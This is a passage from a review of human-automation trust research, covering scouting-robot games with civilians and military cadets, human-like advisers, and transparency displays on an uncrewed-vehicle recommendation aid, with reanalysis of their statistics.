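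A person who followed every recommendation from this robot would have been right 83.3% of the time. People who got no explanation or the two-sensor message did worse, so they would have been better off never overriding the robot. People who got the three-sensor message or confidence statements did better than the robot alone.

Using the 80% figure for the robot's accuracy changes the estimates by at most four percentage points and doesn't change their order. The effect of restarts is less certain. If the logs include repeat visits to buildings after a death, the robot's error rate could differ between participants. Participants might also have remembered where they had died, which could explain why even those without explanations caught more errors than they would have by overriding the robot at random.

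### High trust in a faulty robot

Without explanations, people rated their trust in the perfect robot 2.08 points higher than in the faulty one. With confidence statements, the gap was only 0.03 points, although the faulty robot still made mistakes. In Lee and See's terms, the ratings had lost almost all their resolution, which is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

The higher trust may still have been justified if the messages helped people spot the robot's errors, as Wang and colleagues argue. They contrast these messages with the explanation in a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people learned beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes. That explanation raised trust, but it worked more like an excuse because it could not help anyone judge a particular piece of advice.

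The 2017 analysis supports this argument. Among the 105 people who worked with the faulty robot, trust after the third mission correlated more strongly with the share of correct decisions (r = .538) than with compliance (r = .275). People who rejected a wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one reported the most trust. Those who followed the wrong recommendation reported less, as did those who rejected both.

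However, people's own results may also affect their ratings. Gurney and colleagues found that participants who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even after accounting for which robot they had and how often they followed it. Each additional correct decision was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. The robot's concern for them had not changed, so some of the trust in a helpful robot may just be satisfaction with a mission that went well.

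The comparison also spans two rounds of the study. Everyone who received no explanation took part in the first round, while everyone who received the three-sensor message or a confidence statement took part in the second. Participants were randomly assigned only within each round, so differences between the rounds could have affected the comparison. The researchers also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations, and the group sizes suggest that they came from the second round. If people who were doing badly were more likely to leave, their absence would make these explanations look better than they were.

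The questionnaire may have changed too. Gurney and colleagues had complete answers on the robot's ability from only 78 participants, close to the 81 in the second round. This may be because the second round added questions, perhaps about the microphone. If so, the trust averages from the two rounds do not cover quite the same items.

The perfect robot was also tested in both rounds. Trust in it was about 6.4 to 6.7 in the first round and 6.2 to 6.6 in the second, and correct decisions did not improve. A general difference between the rounds is therefore unlikely to explain why trust in the faulty robot rose by almost two points or why decisions about its advice improved so much. But mission success was higher in the second round even for the perfect robot, so a difference between the rounds could help explain the faulty robot's higher mission success.

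### The null result for the perfect robot

When the robot was always right, the message it gave made no significant difference to trust, understanding, mission success or correct decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people never needed to question this robot and so may not have examined its explanations carefully. This is plausible because participants learned after every building that the robot had been right. Using the estimate from the previous section, an observer who started with no idea of the robot's reliability would put it at 90% after the first mission and 96% after the third. However, the experiment did not measure whether people read the messages, and the result could have other causes.

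The comparison between the two robots is stronger evidence than the null result alone. In *Trust Calibration*, the effect of explanations on trust differed significantly between the faulty and perfect robots (p < .0001). The data show that explanations raised trust more in the faulty robot than in the perfect one, but they don't rule out an effect for the perfect robot.

Trust already averaged 6.39 out of 7 without an explanation, so it could have risen by at most 0.61 points. It was 0.18 points higher with three-sensor messages. Gurney and colleagues' analysis implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points among people with the same robot and message. With groups of 31 and 18, this gives a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.65. The experiment is therefore compatible both with no effect and with the largest effect the scale allowed. The interval may be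 somewhat too wide, since ratings near the top of a scale tend to vary less.

The pilot had found a small difference. People who received the perfect robot's two-sensor message rated its ability at 6.9, against 6.6 for those who received no explanation (p = .0512). Wang and colleagues concluded at the time that explanations can help establish trust even in a fully reliable robot. The 2016 analysis of the same people found no significant effect, partly because it compared more groups and so applied a stricter test. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a study would need roughly 114 people per group, several times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference.

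The mission results are harder to interpret. Participants completed 77.4% of missions without explanations, 91.7% with three-sensor messages and 94.7% with confidence statements. The 17-point gap between no explanations and confidence statements would matter to a real team, but it was not statistically significant because success varied a lot between individuals and the test corrected for comparing many pairs of groups. The published statistics imply that the gap would have needed to be about 22 points to be significant.

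The explanations may not be why two of the groups completed more missions. The two-sensor group also received explanations and completed only about 76%, almost the same as the group without any. Both of those groups were in the first round and the two more successful groups were in the second, so a change to the game or the loss of struggling participants could have produced the same pattern.

There was also no sign that explanations improved people's decisions. People given confidence statements completed the most missions but made the fewest correct decisions. Mission success was only weakly related to correct decisions across the whole experiment (r = .204), so it must have depended heavily on something else, such as when a mistake happened or how fast people worked.

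The compliance figures are weak evidence that confidence statements could do harm. Every override of a perfect robot is a mistake, and people with confidence statements overrode 12.2% of recommendations, or about three in 24, compared with 6.6%, or between one and two, for people without explanations. A message that the robot is "78% confident" understates the reliability of a robot that is never wrong, so anyone who ignores assessments below a certain percentage would reject good advice.

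That possibility needs a larger test. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reanalysed data from 198 of the participants and found that compliance varied by about 15 percentage points among people with the same robot and message. The 5.6-point difference between the two groups therefore has a rough 95% confidence interval from a 14-point fall to a 3-point rise. Part of the variation came from people's initial habits. Those who followed the first recommendation complied with the rest about nine points more often, while a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust others did not predict compliance.

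### A robot that learns from its mistakes

In a later study by Wang and colleagues (2018), cadets at the US Military Academy played the game with robots that were wrong one time in five. The team then turned to robots that improve with experience. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) replaced the ready-made POMDP with reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices based on the rewards and penalties that follow.

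Such a robot has no explicit list of beliefs and goals to fill the template sentences. Its software instead represented its current rules as a decision tree, a series of questions about the sensor readings that ends in a recommendation. The software used the path through the tree to explain a decision, for instance by naming the sensor that had found chemicals. When it changed the tree in response to an outcome, it used the change to produce a second kind of message, about what the robot had learned.

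Participants searched 45 buildings in one mission. One group received no explanations, another received an explanation of each decision the robot made, and a third received explanations of both its decisions and its learning. After a wrong assessment, the third group's robot admitted the error, reported that it had updated its model and told the participant whether its advice would change if its sensors picked up the same readings again.

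Gurney and colleagues report that people who received both kinds of explanation followed the robot significantly more often, and made significantly more correct decisions, than either other group. The higher compliance seemed to come mainly from people accepting advice to leave the gear off. Explaining only the decisions did not produce the same benefit, even though those explanations resembled the sensor reports that had worked well with the faulty scout.

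This robot made five mistakes, two of them potentially deadly, so following every recommendation would have given 40 correct decisions out of 45. Participants averaged only about 29. This left much more disuse for explanations to correct than there was with the perfect scout, whose operators accepted more than nine in ten recommendations even when it explained nothing.

The robot made its first mistake at the sixth building. In Gurney and colleagues' reanalysis of 148 participants, those who followed the robot at the next building complied about 19 points more often over the remaining 38 than those who did not. The published comparisons cover the whole mission, so it is unclear whether a message about learning persuades doubtful people to give the robot another chance right after that mistake.

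## Military cadets and a robot wrong one time in five

Almost all the online players of the scouting game were civilians, and each worked with only one version of the robot. In a 2018 study, Wang and colleagues had students at a US military school each work with eight versions. Every version was wrong about three of 15 buildings, and half of the versions reported how confident they were. The cadets trusted those versions far more and made far better decisions with them, but followed them less often.

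### Eight robots in eight towns

Of the 73 cadets who took part for extra course credit, 61 finished all eight missions. They were 18 to 23 years old, and only three had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue.

Each mission took place in a different town with 15 buildings, and the researchers told the cadets that they would have a new robot each time. The robots differed in three ways, which gave eight combinations. Half added a confidence statement to each verdict. Half looked like a dog, with ears and a nose, and half like a machine on wheels. Half admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms back at base. All the cadets searched the towns in the same order but met the robots in different orders, so practice did not favour any one version.

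*Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same experiment in more detail. Four buildings in each town held a threat. Every robot had a camera that failed to detect gunmen, so the robot declared three of the four safe and correctly warned about only one. It never raised a false alarm.

A mission failed if the cadet had not entered all 15 buildings within ten minutes. A cadet who met a threat without protective gear lost three minutes. The gear took 20 seconds to put on and another 20 to take off.

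| Strategy | Time lost to injuries and gear |
|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 9 min 40 s |
| Never wear the gear | 12 min |
| Put the gear on and take it off at every building | 10 min |
| Wear the gear only at the four dangerous buildings | 2 min 40 s |

A cadet who followed every recommendation had 20 seconds left to search the whole town. Cadets could not succeed by always obeying the robot or by always being cautious, so they had to find out which of its all-clears were wrong.

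### What the confidence statements changed

The table compares the four robots that gave confidence statements with the four that did not. Wang and colleagues did not report the figures in the last two rows, which are approximate calculations from the published averages using the formula for caught errors.

| Measure | Verdict only | With confidence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
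| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the faulty part | 41.4% | 27.5% |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Robot's errors caught | about 0% | about 66% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | about 14% | about 10% |

All the published differences were statistically significant (p ≤ .001), and the test statistics imply fairly precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.7 to 2.5 points for trust and about 13 to 20 percentage points for correct decisions.

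The gap in trust was already there after the first mission, when average trust was 5.00 with confidence statements and 2.91 without. Each cadet had met only one robot by then, so cadets could not have caused the gap by rating one robot low just because another was better.

With confidence statements, the share of all decisions in which a cadet caught an error was (0.851 − 0.80 + 0.211) / 2, or about 0.13. Since the robot was wrong 20% of the time, cadets caught about two of its three errors per mission. Without the statements, the same calculation gives (0.69 − 0.80 + 0.107) / 2, which is slightly below zero. Rounding in the published 69% is enough to produce this impossible negative share.

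The formula works only if needless use of the gear counts as a wrong decision. Some of the wrong decisions must have been of this kind, because 69% correct means more than four and a half wrong decisions per mission, and only four buildings could hurt anyone. This holds even though Wang and colleagues' example of a correct decision, one "ending in safety", might suggest that wearing the gear was always correct.

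An estimate of zero errors caught is still suspiciously low. Cadets given no confidence statements overrode about one recommendation in nine, so overriding at random would have caught about one error in nine. Some of their overrides must have fallen on the robot's one correct warning, where there was no error to catch. Small differences in scoring could also have lowered the estimate, so it is safer to say that these cadets caught almost none of the errors.

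Online players without explanations had caught an estimated 43% of the faulty robot's errors, perhaps because they remembered where they had died. Instead of dying, the cadets lost three minutes and moved on, which removed that advantage. Their result fits this account, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### How cadets used the percentages

In the second town, the robot was 63% confident each time it was wrong. It was 86% confident in its one correct warning and 96% or 97% confident in its correct all-clears. Any cut-off between 63% and 86% would have separated all its errors from its correct verdicts.

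The rules of the game also imply a cut-off. Wearing the gear added 40 seconds and an injury added 180, so the gear was worth wearing whenever the chance of danger exceeded 40/180, or 22%. A cadet who took the robot's percentages at face value would therefore wear it whenever the robot was less than 78% confident that a building was safe. Pynadath and colleagues found that the cadets who made no mistakes behaved as if their cut-off were 80%.

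The 63% figure was not an accurate probability, since all three of those verdicts were wrong. It helped because it was much lower than the other figures. Cadets using this rule would have had no way to spot a wrong verdict given with 97% confidence, and the experiment did not include one.

Cadets got better at using the percentages. Eight of the 68 who completed the second mission made all 15 decisions correctly, compared with 19 of 63 in the seventh and 16 of 62 in the eighth. In any mission, about half of the cadets had a robot that gave percentages, and a perfect score was very unlikely without them. So by the end, roughly half of the cadets who saw percentages were probably using them perfectly.

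In the second mission, six cadets wore protective gear at the three buildings where the robot was 63% confident, but not at the one it had correctly called dangerous with 86% confidence. Pynadath and colleagues interpret this as the cadets ignoring the robot whenever its confidence was below 90%. The cadets may instead have read the percentage as a measure of how safe the building was and stopped paying attention to the verdict. Reporting the chance of danger, rather than confidence in the verdict, might prevent that confusion.

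### Why cadets followed the robots they distrusted

Cadets who received no confidence statements followed the robot about ten percentage points more often but rated it two points lower. Compliance was a poor measure of trust in this game because the robot declared 14 of the 15 buildings safe. A cadet who ignored every message and never wore the gear would still match its recommendations 93% of the time. Between nine and 11 cadets did this in each mission from the third onwards, so their compliance scores were among the highest.

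Cadets who did pay attention had little reason to override a bare all-clear. Three of the 14 all-clears were wrong, so the chance of danger was about 21%. Going in unprotected lost a cadet 39 seconds on average, compared with 40 for wearing the gear. Even a cadet who knew exactly how unreliable the robot was would have gained nothing by wearing the gear after every all-clear.

Cadets made their decisions during the mission but rated their trust afterwards, by which time many had followed the robot's advice and encountered three gunmen. Wang and colleagues think that relying too heavily on the robot led to poor decisions, which then lowered trust.

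Bad results probably explain only part of the gap in trust, however. In the online game, Gurney and colleagues found that correct decisions were most strongly linked to ratings of the robot's benevolence. If that link held for the cadets, 16 percentage points more correct decisions would raise a rating by roughly half a point, a quarter of the observed gap. Gurney and colleagues found no clear link for ratings of ability, the measure the cadet study reported, although many people's answers were incomplete.

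The questionnaire may also have slightly favoured the robots that reported their confidence. One of the 13 items in the ability scale that Gurney and colleagues reproduce is "The robot is aware of its own limitations." A robot that sometimes reports 63% confidence fits that description. If the cadets answered the same items, this one could have moved the average by less than half a point, so most of the difference must have another cause. The simplest explanation is that the cadets found a robot more capable when it warned them about its doubtful verdicts.

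The cadets followed the robot's advice 78.9% of the time, close to its reliability of 80%, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of good calibration. But they still missed about a third of its errors and rejected about a tenth of its good advice. Their calibration was much better than without the statements, though the similar percentages overstate it.

### Feeling informed and finding the fault

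After each mission, the cadets rated statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process" and answered one test question about which of the robot's components needed repair. With confidence statements, they rated their understanding higher (3.65 against 2.75) but passed the test less often (27.5% against 41.4%).

The percentages did not directly help cadets with the test. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets used the percentages to make decisions without thinking about where they came from. Cadets who got only a verdict had to learn from experience, and tried to work out what was wrong with the robot. They also walked into more gunmen, and each encounter was another clue that the camera was broken.

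The test may have been flawed. Wang and colleagues describe the "audio/video processing units" as faulty, while Pynadath and colleagues report that the microphone was perfectly accurate and only the camera failed. If cadets had to name both the camera and the microphone to pass, those who correctly named only the camera would have been marked wrong. This could help explain the low scores overall, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of robot, since it would have affected both.

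With the statements, the cadets' ratings of how well they understood the robot were also still below the midpoint of the scale. They believed they understood it somewhat better, but not fully.

For a soldier on a single patrol, knowing when to put on the gear may matter more than knowing which part of the robot has failed. Identifying the fault becomes more important when someone has to repair the robot, or when its confidence is no longer a useful warning. For example, a cadet who knows that the camera misses gunmen can still be careful after an all-clear given with 97% confidence. Reports from each sensor might have helped cadets both decide when to put on the gear and identify the fault, but the cadet study did not include them.

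### A dog-like body and a promise to learn

Wang and colleagues found that after the first mission, cadets trusted a dog-like robot less than a machine-like one, with average ratings of 3.58 and 4.39 (p = .014). The difference was no longer significant from the second mission onwards. The researchers had expected cadets to trust the dog-like robot more, because people already trust dogs.

Across all eight missions, average trust was 3.96 for the dog-like robots and 4.10 for the machine-like ones (p = .061). Most of this difference came from the first mission, and the average gap over the other seven was about 0.04 points. Appearance had no significant effect on compliance, correct decisions or understanding, even in the first mission.

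The researchers suggest that the machine-like robot looked as if it had better sensors, which would matter for scouting. The cadets then relied less on first impressions and more on how the robots behaved. The early effect needs replicating. It comes from comparing two groups of about 30 cadets, and the researchers tested trust separately after each mission. With eight such tests, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about one time in nine. The researchers had predicted an effect at the start, which counts in the finding's favour, but they expected it to go in the opposite direction.

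The promise to learn had no significant main effect on any measure. Trust was higher with the promise (3.13 versus 2.86) when the robot gave no confidence statements, but about the same (5.05 versus 5.09) when it did. The interaction just missed significance (p = .054). Even if the first difference was real, it was about an eighth as large as the effect of the confidence statements. The cadets also never saw a robot keep its promise, because each robot left after one mission. The robot that learned during its mission was a fairer test of the idea.

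### Human-like agents when reliability falls

The cadet study kept the robots' reliability constant, so it could not show whether appearance protects trust when a machine becomes less reliable. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments with advisers that ranged from a plain computer to a human-like agent and whose reliability gradually declined. People's trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, which the researchers call trust resilience. When the advisers also tried to repair trust, as a person might after a mistake, the differences between them largely disappeared.

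*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, received a recommendation and then made a final decision. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

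The change of task may explain the disagreement. Learners who have already committed to an answer can compare it with the advice, which could make bad advice easier to reject, whoever gives it. The original effect may also have been smaller than it first seemed. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) cites an analysis of 25 older studies in which adding a human-like face explained only about 2% of the variation in trust.

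Carter and colleagues propose that a machine's appearance can raise people's expectations at first but that experience soon corrects them. They argue that a human-like feature improves calibration only if it helps people predict when the machine will fail. They tested this with 98 students who identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. An automated adviser was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it 50% reliable overall.

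Some students saw a humanoid robot face and others saw a camera lens. The adviser spoke in one of three ways: (1) in a monotone, (2) with a pitch that rose and fell at random, or (3) with a falling pitch for correct information and a rising, questioning pitch for incorrect information. The researchers told the students in the third group what the pitch meant and trained them to recognize it.

The face made no difference to average trust, which was 4.93 with both the humanoid and the lens. The informative voice, however, improved decisions. The researchers measured these with *d′*, a score for how well people separate good advice from bad, where zero means they cannot tell the two apart. Students with the informative voice scored 4.54, compared with 2.06 for the monotone and 2.16 for the random voice.

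Trust ratings were much less sensitive to the type of voice. They averaged 5.39 for the informative voice and 4.90 for the random one, with almost no evidence that these differed. A designer who looked only at the questionnaire could have missed most of the informative voice's benefit.

The result for the face is weaker than it looks, because students who saw the humanoid rated the adviser no more human-like than students who saw the lens did. Another 17 people, who saw both images, rated the humanoid as clearly more human-like. People may notice such a difference only when they can compare, and a soldier who works with one robot usually has nothing to compare it with.

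The informative voice worked much like the cadets' percentages. Both signals were reliably different when the machine was wrong, and both mattered far more than its appearance. Appearance can influence trust more when people have no better way of judging the advice, which may be why de Visser and colleagues found an effect that the later experiments did not.

It is also unclear whether an army should want trust resilience. It helps if people keep trusting a machine after one unlucky failure. But if the machine's advice has really become worse, continued trust leads to misuse, and a human-like appearance that slows the loss of trust would make the team less safe.

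### Agents with military rank

Making a machine human-like might also lead people to treat it as a superior or a subordinate. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, studied this with 31 people who guided aircraft past enemy fire in a simple air-traffic game. Each player had a two-star rank. The agents advising them wore one, two or three stars, and looked like either a man in an army-green shirt or a machine. All the agents made errors equally often.

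The researchers counted an accepted recommendation as trust and anything else as a lack of trust. The odds that a player would accept advice were about a third lower with machine-like agents than with human-like ones (odds ratio 0.68). Players accepted about 21% of all recommendations, so this means they accepted roughly 24% from human-like agents and 18% from machine-like ones. They were also more likely to accept advice from one-star agents than from three-star agents (odds ratio 1.56). Gall and Stanton had expected players to trust high-ranking human-like agents more than low-ranking ones, as people often do with senior officers.

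Players blamed the human-like three-star agent more than the human-like one-star agent for failures, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Some said they expected more from a three-star teammate. The researchers link both results to the players' attitudes to authority, since the players on average disagreed with statements such as "Employees should not express disagreement to their managers." Cadets and soldiers, who live within a strict hierarchy, might respond differently to stars on a robot.

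However, the stars may not have worked as intended. Players rated how much each agent seemed like a leader or a follower, and the ratings did not differ by rank (p = .921). The analysis covered 8,195 decisions from only 31 people and appears to treat those decisions as independent. Decisions by the same player tend to be similar, so the p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

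The effect of human-likeness is uncertain for other reasons. The human-like agents greeted players aloud with "I am here to help the mission succeed," while the machine-like ones were silent, so players may have responded to the friendly message rather than the face. Ignoring a recommendation counted as a lack of trust, but players had only 40 seconds per mission and might not have had time to act on it. These differences could explain why Gall and Stanton found an effect on behaviour when neither the cadet study nor the periscope experiment did.

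### Threat assessments that people can check by eye

A robot can also seem human-like in the way it reasons. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) had 118 students play a soldier checking a motorcade's route for threats with a robot partner. At each of 24 stops, the robot declared the scene safe or threatening and gave its reasons. Half of the students got physical reasons, such as a weapon-shaped object on an X-ray image, while the others got psychological ones, such as signs of stress in people's faces or voices.

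The researchers expected students to trust physical evidence more, but the kind of reasoning made no significant difference overall. The manipulation was fairly weak, since students rated the psychological robot's judgements as only slightly more psychological than the physical robot's (3.24 against 2.81 out of 5).

Students also differed in ways the average did not show. Before the task, they rated how much confidence they would have in robots that judge people's emotions and intentions. Students with more confidence trusted their partner more if they had the psychological robot (r = .42), but there was almost no relationship among those with the physical robot (r = −.10). Soldiers with different beliefs about robots might therefore react differently to the same explanation, even if it has no effect on average.

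Trust depended most on whether the robot's verdict matched what the students could see. It averaged about 4 out of 5 when the robot described a calm street as safe, or a street with broken windows and angry people as threatening. It fell to about 2.5 when the verdict didn't match the scene. This is partly reasonable, because visible danger is evidence about whether the robot is right. But the students never learned whether it had been right, so their ratings show how plausible they found its verdicts, not how well they judged its reliability.

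A scouting robot is most useful when it detects something its partner cannot see. In one of Lin and colleagues' scenes, seven people stood near a bus stop outside some office buildings. The robot that gave physical reasons reported that an X-ray showed a weapon, and the one that gave psychological reasons reported agitated speech that the cadets could not hear. Trust was relatively low in both cases, though somewhat higher for the X-ray. The cadets had no view inside the buildings that could contradict the robot, so the experiment could not show whether they would trust a confident warning about a place that looked safe.

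## Advice on uncrewed vehicles at 65% and 90% reliability

The scouting robots were either perfect or wrong about one time in five or six. How useful an explanation is may depend on how often the machine errs, and psychologists at the University of Western Australia tested this with an aid that recommends uncrewed vehicles for missions. They designed its displays in consultation with Australian defence scientists. A fuller display largely stopped people from rejecting an unreliable aid's good advice, but it did not help them catch more of a reliable aid's errors.

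### Choosing a vehicle

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 120 missions to each of 193 people, whose average age was 20.6. Each mission offered two vehicles, which could be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats. An aid called the Recommender proposed one of them as Plan A, and the operator had 60 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B.

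Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, with lower figures better for all three. Their weights varied by mission, and could be 80%, 10% and 10%, for example. A map showed both vehicles' figures and four conditions, such as thunderstorms, that could raise or lower a vehicle's figures only if they were on its path.

In an invented example, travel time has a weight of 80%. A drone needs 36 minutes. A ground vehicle needs 30, plus 14 for a storm on its path, so the drone is better. If the Recommender adds only 4 minutes for the storm, it estimates 34 minutes for the ground vehicle and wrongly proposes it. If it adds 10, it estimates 40 and correctly proposes the drone, even though its estimate is still wrong.

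The Western Australian experiments used three main levels of transparency, though the details varied a little between experiments. Each level includes the information in the one above it.

| Transparency | What the display adds | In the storm example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Larger rows for qualities with more weight | Travel time has the largest row |
| Medium | The aid's final score for each quality and, in some versions, which vehicle is "better" | Ground vehicle: 34 minutes, "better" |
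| High | The conditions the aid counted and how much it added or subtracted for each | A storm symbol and "+4" |

With the medium display, an operator has to find the storm on the map and add 14 to 30 to see that 34 is wrong. With the high display, the operator only has to compare the 4 with the 14 on the map. If the aid has missed the storm altogether, the symbol is absent.

The researchers match the three displays roughly to the levels of the SAT model. The high display fits least well, because much of what it adds is the arithmetic behind a score, which is closer to reasoning (level 2) than to a forecast (level 3).

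Gegoff and colleagues used only the medium and high displays and combined each with a 65% or a 90% reliable aid, making four groups of 48 or 49 people. The researchers told participants in advance that the aid was either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" but not perfect. After each mission, participants learned whether the aid's figures and advice had been right.

The 65% and 90% reliability levels are the shares of missions on which both the figures and the advice were right. The aids recommended the right vehicle somewhat more often, because some wrong figures still led to the right choice.

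### What the fuller display changed

Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's figures were accurate. Gegoff and colleagues counted a *hit* when someone accepted correct advice and judged the figures correctly, but a *correct rejection* only required turning down wrong advice.

| Aid and display | Hits | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 65% reliable, medium | ≈83% | ≈67% |
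| 65% reliable, high | ≈93% | 76% |
| 90% reliable, medium | ≈93% | 67% |
| 90% reliable, high | ≈95% | 65% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published averages and test statistics. When groups are about equal in size, the effects in such a design are proportional to the square roots of their F statistics. The high display raised hits by 6 percentage points overall (F = 27.4), so the interaction between display and reliability (F = 13.2) corresponds to √(13.2/27.4) × 6, or about 4 points. Reliability also made a difference of about 6 points overall, so its effect was roughly 10 points (6 + 4) with the medium display and 2 points (6 − 4) with the high one.

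The 10-point gap was significant (p < .001) and the 2-point gap was not (p = .08). Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the extra disuse of the unreliable aid, and say that no earlier study had shown this. But the experiment with the faulty scouting robot had already provided similar evidence, since people seem to have rejected far fewer of the robot's correct recommendations when it reported three sensors or its confidence.

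The term "disuse" is slightly too broad here, because someone who accepted the right vehicle but failed to notice a harmless error in the figures also did not score a hit. The less reliable aid made more harmless errors, which could have lowered its hit rate. Gegoff and colleagues found the same effects or stronger ones on the 90 missions that were identical for both aids, so the mix of errors cannot explain the result. But some of the gap may still come from misjudged figures rather than rejected advice.

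People were also faster with the high display, taking an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds with the medium display. They rated their workload lower too, at 53.0 out of 100 compared with 57.6.

A later experiment suggests that these savings depend on which displays are compared. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) included a group with no extra information. Correct decisions took this group 14.2 seconds, compared with 15.7 for the high display and 19.9 for the medium one. Workload was also lowest without extra information and highest with the medium display. A partly explained score seems to take the most work, because the operator has to reconstruct the calculation. The group without extra information also had less to do, because it had no figures to judge.

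Trust averaged 3.14 out of 5 for the 90% aid and 2.30 for the 65% aid, and the display had no significant effect on it. In the scouting game, by contrast, confidence statements raised trust in the faulty robot almost to the level of trust in the perfect one. The vehicle operators had been told in advance how reliable their aid was, which may have anchored their ratings. Their decisions with the unreliable aid improved even though their trust in it did not increase.

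### Why errors by the reliable aid got through

With the high-transparency display, people rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the aid that was 65% reliable, but 65% from the aid that was 90% reliable. Gegoff and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency did not prevent the misuse that comes with high reliability.

They explain it with theories that people monitoring machines attend to information in proportion to its expected value. If an aid makes a mistake on 35 missions in 100, an operator who checks every time makes about two fruitless checks for each mistake found. If it makes a mistake on ten in 100, the operator makes nine. It is therefore sensible to check the second aid less, but operators who don't read its explanations closely cannot use them to find errors. Wang and colleagues suggested a similar reason why the perfect scout's explanations made no detectable difference.

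The experiment did not record what participants looked at. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have skipped the extra information, or read it without understanding it. Participants did not stop checking altogether, since they still caught about two-thirds of the reliable aid's errors.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) measured more directly how often people checked the advice. Participants could verify it with a calculator, but lost money each time they did. People with the more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. When a wrong decision would cost more, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice.

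Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time without reducing accuracy. That is fair when most advice is right, but an operator's habit of checking less would be riskier if the machine began to fail in a new way.

The evidence for misuse in the 65% and 90% experiment is also weaker than the evidence for disuse. Across all four groups, reliability, transparency and their interaction had no significant effects on correct rejections. The 11-point difference comes from one planned comparison, with a reported p of .02 that appears to be one-sided. A two-sided test would give about .04.

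The 90% aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 of the 120 missions, and some of those errors were harmless, so each person had few chances to reject wrong advice. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, for the high display's effect on how often people caught this aid's errors runs from a 15-point fall to an 11-point rise, so the display may have helped a little, done nothing or done harm.

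The estimates also suggest another reading, in which transparency helped people catch errors when errors were common enough to be worth looking for, and high reliability did not increase misuse. Three of the four groups rejected about two-thirds of the wrong advice, and the fourth, which had the 65% aid and the high-transparency display, rejected more.

The more reliable aid's higher rate of misuse also does not make it more dangerous overall, because it makes fewer errors. If every inaccurate mission had led to wrong advice, then over 100 missions operators with the high display would have accepted three or four of the 90% aid's ten errors (about 35%) and about eight of the 65% aid's 35 errors (24%).

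### Better acceptance, more bias

The same one-sided benefit appears when the aid's reliability stays fixed. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students each complete 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, using an aid that was right 75% of the time. In this study, a hit meant only accepting correct advice. High transparency raised the hit rate (d = 0.70 for people who received no other help) but had no effect on correct rejections. A d of 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.

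It also made people more biased towards agreeing with the aid (d = 0.63), although they became better at telling right advice from wrong. These two results are compatible, as the standard formulas show:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2**

*H* is the share of correct advice that people accept, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The first score, *d′*, was also used in the periscope experiment. A more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to agree with the advice.

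Suppose people accept 88% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and a new display raises the first figure to 94% without changing the second. Discrimination improves from 1.70 to 2.08, and bias moves from −0.33 to −0.52, which means people are more inclined to agree. A stronger bias toward agreeing does not prove more misuse, because people here accept no more wrong advice than before. Readers also need to know how often people rejected wrong advice.

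Some studies have also found more misuse with greater transparency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency reduced correct rejections and worsened discrimination. In a 2017 review for Australia's defence department, Bhaskara concluded that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best outcome. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarized in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency greatly improved accuracy across many kinds of automation but also increased people's dependence on the automation.

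The design of the high display may contribute to the bias. For each quality, it outlines the aid's preferred vehicle in green, even when the aid has miscalculated. An operator who glances at the outlines then sees support for wrong advice, and finds the mistake only by comparing the numbers with the map. In the three-sensor messages from the faulty scout, by contrast, the contradiction was in the message itself.

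Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations themselves discourage scrutiny. The 142 participants did 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%, but slightly lowered people's ability to tell whether the system's figures were accurate, from 94% to 93% (p = .04).

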